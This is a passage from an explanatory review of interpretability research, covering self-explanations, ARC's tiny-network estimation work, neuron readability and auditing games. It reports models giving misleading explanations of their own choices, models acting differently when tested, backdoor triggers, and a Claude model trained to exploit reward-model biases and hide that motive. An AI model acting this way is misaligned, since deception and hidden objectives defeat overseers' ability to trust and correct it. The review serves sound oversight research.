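An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, which counts as a gain of 33%. Explanations from the 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has some knowledge of its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

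Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An overseer who relied on that explanation would have predicted the second choice incorrectly, and might never have suspected that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

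In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found much less self-knowledge when they asked models how they behave in general. They measured the rates of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about agents in general.

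The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain a decision they had just made, then tested the explanation on a very similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast their own behaviour across different conditions, including the kinds of misconduct an overseer would worry about most. A model could explain one diagnosis with some accuracy and still predict poorly whether it would lie.

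It is also unclear how much people would gain from the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested. Hong and Roth gave their task to two language models as well as to the volunteers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people, though the models' averages cover a larger set of questions. On the questions that people also answered, the language model that Hong and Roth used for comparison made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

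## Can specialists fully understand a tiny neural network?

Most people in the experiments described so far spent minutes or hours with a model, and few studied models for a living. Specialists can take as long as they like, write their own tools and run a network millions of times, but they too have failed to fully understand some very small networks.

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC wants to predict from a network's weights whether it could ever behave dangerously. Its researchers believe they more or less fully understand one network with 32 parameters, but they put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. ARC reports no comparable effort on networks of sizes in between, so the limit of their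 understanding could be anywhere in that range.

### A network that finds the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list one number at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which means that they keep a small memory, the hidden state, and update it after each number:

- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)
- logits = W_oh hₙ

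Here h is the hidden state, with one value for each neuron, and xₜ is the next number on the list, starting with x₀. The three Ws are grids of weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. After the last number, the network computes a score, or logit, for each position in the list, and its answer is the position with the highest score. With d neurons and n numbers, the grids hold d + d² + dn weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

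For lists of two numbers, ARC built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. If A and B are the two neurons and x is the latest number, it works like this:

- new A = ReLU(B − A + x)
- new B = ReLU(A − B − x)
- score for the first position = A − B
- score for the second position = B − A

For the list (3, 1), both neurons start at zero. After the 3, A is 3 and B would be −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the hidden state is (3, 0). After the 1, A would be 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and B is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the hidden state is (0, 2). The scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second position, which holds the second-largest number.

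The same thing happens with any two numbers. After the first number, A − B equals that number, because A holds it if it is positive and B holds its size if it is negative. After the second, A − B equals the second number minus the first, so the first position gets a positive score exactly when the first number is smaller. The network only subtracts, and it needs two neurons only because ReLU would turn a negative number into zero.

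### Deducing accuracy from the weights

The trained network is a messier version of this one, and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong when the numbers come from a standard bell curve. ARC wanted to explain why the trained network is so accurate. Unusually, its researchers look for an explanation in the form of a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy that they deduce from its weights instead of measuring it on sampled test cases.

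Such an estimate can be very crude. Someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions could put its accuracy at 10%. To do better, she has to find reasons in the weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the center's researchers says the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles what has been seen. The rule also applies to the network's parts, so if two neurons were active together on a hundred inputs, she can't assume that they usually are.

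For the ten-parameter network, the deduction starts from the fact that every step is either linear or a ReLU. The possible pairs of numbers therefore fall into six regions, and within each region a simple formula gives the difference between the scores:

score for second position − score for first position = a × first number − b × second number

Both a and b are positive, but their values differ from region to region. In four regions, knowing whether a or b is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the pairs of numbers that are closest together, and there the network is accurate only if a and b are almost equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers in a pair are about that close to each other. Geometry then gives an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which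 is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network.

ARC scores these estimates in two ways. One is to compare the computation they need with the computation needed for sampling, which means running the network on random lists and counting its mistakes. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to find this error rate, whereas the deduction took a few operations.

The other score, surprise accounting, comes from ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures how much an explanation leaves to luck, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single coin toss. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly (an invented example). To someone with no idea how it works, that is as surprising as 1,000 heads in a row, or 1,000 bits. A good explanation makes the result unsurprising. But if the explanation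 depends on facts about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, those facts add surprise of their own. For the ten-parameter network, nearly all the surprise comes from such facts:

| What the explanation has to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative | 10 bits |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 bits |
| Which of a and b is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
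| That a and b match to one part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

By ARC's definition, people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting its weights, both expressed in bits. The explanation shouldn't rely on more coincidences than training had to produce. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a and b almost equal, but it didn't measure the amount of optimisation directly. The count also depends on what one considers a typical network before looking at this one, a choice that ARC's researchers have acknowledged is somewhat arbitrary.

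### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one by one would take too many steps to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle similar regions together. Their estimate was roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes this more or less amounts to full understanding, though it is less sure than it is about the ten-parameter network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time.

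The 432-parameter network has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so there are too many regions to check one by one. The researchers instead looked for features, meaning internal signals, and found five neurons they could interpret.

Two of these, neurons 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. With the list 3, 1, 5, 4, they would hold approximately these values:

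| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one, which is 5 − 4 = 1 at the end of this list. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest. Without the 5, the largest number is 4, so it holds 4 − 4 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These signals are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

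ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn. It is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, so it can't be a neuron-by-neuron copy of the trained network, which has 16. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that engineers design around a known algorithm: ordinary training can leave such a network with weights that no longer carry out the algorithm.

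The 432-parameter network is still only partly understood. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. Their descriptions of the five readable neurons are also only approximate, with larger errors for the more complex ones. As a result, they couldn't deduce from the weights why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 80%.

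Sampling can estimate the network's accuracy with little computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an ordinary laptop can quickly test the network on 1,000 lists, which would typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights, using the same amount of computation, and says it would consider this "a major research breakthrough". The method would have to work on average across many altered copies of the network, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

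### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers publicly attempted the challenge. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 approximately follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in their signals, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, hadn't studied most of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

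The other reader, Keane, simplified the lists by replacing every number except the two largest with zero. The network made no mistakes on these lists, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its errors by interfering. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy. The network also seemed to represent its answer differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane then worked out that, for a given set of active neurons at each step, the calculation is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse. But Keane reached this account partly by watching the network run, and for a mechanistic estimate one would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights.

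ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with ordinary layered networks whose weights are random. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs, by working out how the signals in each layer are likely to be distributed. ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), reports results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

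So ARC can beat sampling on a random network more than 700 times the size of the trained one it failed on. In a random network, the signals stay close to bell curves, and the method tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make some more complicated departures important, and the method can't identify which ones. ARC suspects it could give the method this information and update it at each training step, but expects that to be much harder.

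In 2026, ARC also launched a contest to improve its methods for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The first phase had 311 entrants. One of them, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* (2026) that language models ran most of the experiments behind nearly every late write-up. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor. The networks in this phase had 32 layers, and at that depth pure formulas did worse than carefully chosen samples. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. Two teams found by trial and error that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could explain why.

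So better estimates can come without much understanding, even with a lot of help from AI. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, says much work remains on the structure that training creates. It says ARC doesn't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### One task, several algorithms

Most research on small networks aims to describe the algorithm a network has learned, which is a looser goal than ARC's. In Bau Lab's monthly series *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, one puzzle is to work out how a small network finds the largest number in a list, and another is to work out how a network counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten.

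A well-known success of this approach involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. In 2022, researchers looked inside a small network that had learned modular addition and found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle, added the two angles and read off the answer.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained more networks on the same task, using a circle of 59 numbers. Some learned this "clock" method, but others learned one that nobody had described before, which the researchers called "pizza". The pizza networks found the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of adding the two angles.

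A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie in the same direction from the centre, halfway between 12 and 1. The pair 9 and 4 also adds up to 1 o'clock, and its midpoint lies on the same straight line through the centre, but on the opposite side. Every other total has its own line, so the line gives the answer. The method works poorly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read.

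Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method side by side, and others used more complicated procedures. A clock network and a pizza network can give identical answers, so testing their outputs wouldn't tell them apart. The 2022 account was right about the network it described, but Zhong and colleagues showed that it might not apply to another network trained on the same sums. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to estimate whether two networks share an explanation without first explaining either, which could help researchers tell when a network needs a new explanation.

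Researchers can also disagree about a single network. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, posted two networks and challenged people to find the secret rule behind the labels each had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, which classified images. The second labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as true or false, after training on about half of the pairs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no program that described what this network did, and argued that looking for one wasn't practical because the network seemed to base each label on nearby pairs in its training data. Casper marked this challenge as solved, but with an asterisk.

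Another researcher later argued that the second network did contain an algorithm. For each value of the first number, the network seemed to learn whether the label stayed the same or switched once or twice as the second number rose, and roughly where it switched. Four deliberately chosen neurons, out of 1,024 in one layer, could reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. The researcher also set a network's weights by hand so that it followed the secret rule perfectly, but said this didn't prove the trained network worked the same way. Casper found the case compelling, but still wanted to know why the network made mistakes mainly near the curved boundaries between true and false.

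ARC's stricter standard would help in a dispute like this. If each side had to deduce the network's accuracy from its own explanation of the network, researchers could compare both estimates with the measured accuracy, and an explanation that didn't account for the network's mistakes would score lower.

Some trained networks contain short programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on inputs of fewer than 50 items and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. The researchers translated most of the networks that still worked on the longer inputs into short programs, in a language that mirrors how transformers compute. They generally couldn't translate networks of similar size that failed on the longer inputs. For each task they kept only the network that did best on long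 inputs, so the results don't show how common translatable networks are. But they suggest that a network's readability depends partly on whether it has learned a general method. The 432-parameter network, which gets about one list in 21 wrong, may not contain a short program.

### Is ARC's standard too strict?

An overseer could reasonably doubt that a full explanation of that network would help her. She can measure its accuracy by running it, and the explanation would only give her the same figure, 95.3%. People in the earlier experiments caught wrong outputs and repaired faulty curves without fully understanding the model.

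Even the partial account could show a tester where to look for mistakes. The five readable neurons start their record of the largest number at zero, so they lose any negative number as soon as the next number arrives. They should therefore be of little use when the second-largest number is negative, which happens in about 1% of random lists. The other neurons may make up for this.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. That would fall well short of ARC's standard, because someone can understand each neuron and still not know what the neurons do together. Understanding individual neurons might still be enough to find a particular fault.

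ARC's main reply is that some failures are too rare to show up in tests but might become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a model's structure could help estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. All three occur together with a chance of one in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect the catastrophe. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each chance separately, using about three million runs in total. Tiny networks are good for practising this kind of deduction because anyone can check the result by running the network.

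ARC also expects a computer program, not the overseer, to read the explanation and use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. ARC says the explanation could therefore be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. This partly concedes the objection, because if the plan succeeded, the overseer would have a much better estimate of the danger but might understand the model no better than before.

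ARC argues that understanding AlgZoo's networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, a goal that other researchers would give up in favour of more practical ones. Language models can easily do the same tasks as these networks, so a full explanation of a language model would have to include how it does them. It might use a method that is easier to understand than the 432-parameter network's, but that isn't guaranteed.

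Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, presents its work as a backup plan in case existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of that at 20–30%. The plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

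AlgZoo offers little support for the second bet so far, since training a 432-parameter network is easy and ARC's researchers couldn't explain the trained network. They worked largely by hand, though, and ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

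## Which obstacles grow with the size of a model, and which do not?

If most people misjudge a short price formula, and specialists can't fully explain 432 parameters, it is tempting to conclude that nobody will ever understand a large language model. The argument has three steps:

1. People who can see the whole of a small model often fail to predict its outputs or notice its mistakes.
2. Large models contain far more to understand than small ones.
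3. So people who can see inside large models will fail too.

The conclusion follows only if the same sort of people attempt the same sort of task, and if whatever made the small models hard to understand doesn't shrink as models grow. Some obstacles get worse with size, but others stay the same or disappear.

Arithmetic stops being an obstacle with large models. Many people who had a worksheet for a logistic regression still got its answer wrong, probably because they had to do the sums themselves, but nobody would ask an overseer to multiply billions of weights by hand. Anchoring and overconfidence don't depend on the number of parameters. People who overrate their understanding of a chart with one curve could just as easily overrate their understanding of a circuit diagram. The evidence of these two biases from small models therefore applies to large ones, whether or not large models contain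 more to understand.

### More time and narrower questions

Most participants in the experiments were lay people who spent an hour or less with a model, but a company could give trained specialists months to study one. Training alone doesn't guarantee success. Most of the data scientists who examined the census model missed the planted faults, and the Alignment Research Center's specialists failed to fully explain the 432-parameter network, though a full explanation is an unusually demanding goal.

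An overseer may only need to answer one question, such as which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, matches a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, it should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers scored each neuron by its effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons and froze the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and altering them changed the answer.

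A list of 200 neurons is much shorter than a list of 8 billion parameters. But the researchers showed only that these neurons reproduce the behaviour, not that a person can follow how they do it. The verb task also used only four simple sentence patterns.

Specialists may not even need a circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons whose descriptions suggested they respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

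Many of the internal signals in large language models correspond to things people have words for, which is another advantage they have over the 432-parameter network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its answer. Such a list would be much easier to use than a grid of weights. However, Gurnee and colleagues believe these concepts sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing".

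### Is one unit harder to understand in a larger network?

Larger networks might be expected to be easier to read, because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several unrelated patterns, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine networks that classify images. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

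The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk and tested them on 767 units. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. This task is forward simulation of one part of a network instead of the whole.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse when the examples were computer-generated images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

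Zimmermann and colleagues were disappointed that units in larger image classifiers were not clearly easier to understand, because this meant scale alone would not make units readable. But the units were not clearly harder to understand either, even with 13 times as many parameters, which counts against the argument that units become harder to understand as models grow. The range of sizes is narrow by current standards, though, and image classifiers may differ from language models.

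The 80% also came from an easy test, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Even this small change made scores drop sharply, and people who had seen artificial examples did little better than guessing. They had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but not much about how it responds to less extreme images.

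### The 2026 case for readable neurons

Until recently, many researchers thought that studying neurons was a poor way to understand language models. Anthropic (2023) said that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts.

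Cammarata, who helped establish this view, now argues that it rests on a misreading of the evidence. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. Cammarata also trained improved versions of GoogLeNet across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger one separate neurons respond to particular cars. If these findings hold, larger models give people more concepts to learn, but the individual concepts don't become stranger.

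Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on how weak a signal must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

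*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a version of Llama responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the name of the Gospel and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons simultaneously added two unrelated concepts only about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

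*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata also worked on, reports the most detailed measurements. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a language model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This resembles the easy version of Zimmermann and colleagues' test, but with a language model making the predictions instead of a person.

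Tigges and colleagues argue that weak signals matter less, because neurons had most of their influence when their activity was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. But Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did much worse even at the 99th percentile, which would fall within that top 3%. The comparison is rough because the networks and tests were so different, but it is still unclear whether people could use these descriptions to predict the responses that matter.

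### How many neurons a single word needs

Even if single neurons don't get harder to understand, a reader has more of them to deal with. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a team measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, which is a word or part of a word. They kept the most active neurons, set the others to zero, and allowed the model's predictions to become only slightly worse (a 2.9% rise in the usual measure of error). They tested 23 open models, including these four families:

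| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose so much that the largest model still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Other factors also matter, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

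Checking every neuron in a large model would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply that it has about 1.3 million neurons, so testing them all at the same price per unit would cost nearly $5 million. AI agents might do much of the work for less. The number of neurons is therefore a smaller obstacle than the number of ways they can interact.

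### Networks with most connections removed

One way to reduce the interactions is to train a network with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

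They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type.

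Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one bracket or two. Python needs two when the last item of a list is itself a list. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. In an invented example, two open brackets among 10 symbols would give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 would give only 0.02. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

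This is stronger evidence of understanding than most experiments on small models produced. The researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes they had not yet seen, and the prediction held for models they had not analyzed. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

The method also makes models less capable. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, so size helps in this respect. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a readable frontier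 model this way.

Instead, they suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other type. They propose building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

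### Why understanding the parts is not enough

Suppose one neuron in a chatbot responds to requests for dangerous chemical recipes and another responds to signs that the user is a chemistry teacher. Someone could know exactly what each one responds to and still not know whether the chatbot will refuse a teacher who asks for such a recipe. It might refuse everyone or make an exception for teachers, depending on how later parts of the network combine the two signals.

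Anthropic's 2023 plan for understanding whole networks was to find out what each component does and how the components interact. The recent work on neurons mostly makes progress on the first task. The second grows faster with model size. The neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 98 million pairs, while those that the largest model needs form about 41 billion, more than 400 times as many. Some behaviours may also depend on three or more neurons at once. Most combinations probably don't matter, but researchers still have to find the ones that do.

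Even in the sparse models, the connections quickly became hard to trace. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They thought this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose main components have 283 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can also belong to several circuits and do something different in each. An explanation that is right for one task may therefore be wrong for another.

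Small errors in describing the parts can also add up. If a reader had a 95% chance of correctly predicting each neuron in a circuit, and her errors were independent, she would get every neuron right about 54% of the time in a circuit of 12 neurons and 0.6% of the time in a circuit of 100. Errors matter less when many neurons push in the same direction, because a few of them make little difference to the total. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A reader might therefore see which fact a model is recalling without getting every neuron right. She would have less room for error where one signal can reverse the effect of another, as with the chemistry teacher.

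According to Newsroom America, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is only the share of neurons with one main job.

### Concepts that people don't have

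A powerful model may also use ideas that no person has thought of. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could help break such solutions into manageable pieces.

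People can learn some of these ideas. Been Kim of Google DeepMind tested whether chess grandmasters could learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program. The grandmasters practised on puzzles instead of reading explanations, and their scores improved. Their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is hard to tell how fully.

These were some of the best chess players in the world, and they already knew almost everything else about the game. An overseer is unlikely to have that much expertise in every field where a general-purpose model works. This obstacle probably grows more with a model's abilities than with its size. Cammarata's larger image networks mostly made finer distinctions between familiar things such as cars, whereas AlphaZero became better at chess than any person.

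### Behaviour that changes under test

A formula for apartment prices gives the same price in an experiment as in a real sale, but a large language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity directly.

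But researchers usually find circuits and describe neurons by running a model on text they have chosen. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that this research was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that matters only in such a situation could look inactive or harmless in every passage the researchers checked.

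## Do tools for looking inside language models help people find hidden faults?

An overseer who inspects a new language model and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model is safe or she missed something. Auditing games remove this doubt because one group of researchers, often called the red team, trains a known fault into the model. Another group, the blue team, isn't told what the fault is and tries to find it with the tools and access that the rules allow. The red team can then score the result, most simply by checking whether the blue team named the fault. Some games also include harmless models, so that a team can't win by calling every model faulty.

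Finding a hidden fault is closer to an overseer's job than predicting the price of an apartment is. An overseer has to work out which of many possible faults a model has, but she doesn't have to foresee every output.

### A model that played to its graders

Anthropic ran the best-known game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted fault involved reward models, which companies use to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers roughly as human raters would, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has biases, the chatbot can learn to exploit them and get high scores for worse answers.

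The red team invented 52 such biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on these biases. The team first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed all 52, then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to find the one motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits, which was to get high scores from reward models.

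According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four research teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, a lead researcher, told VentureBeat that such audits take teams of people "a few days".

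Four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The winning teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

Some researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are additional models that split a network's internal activity into features. They found features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even during harmless conversations. Another successful method was to make the model write the user's next message, which didn't require looking inside it. The red team had trained the model to hide this objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. Marks said the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans".

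### Replaying the game with AI investigators

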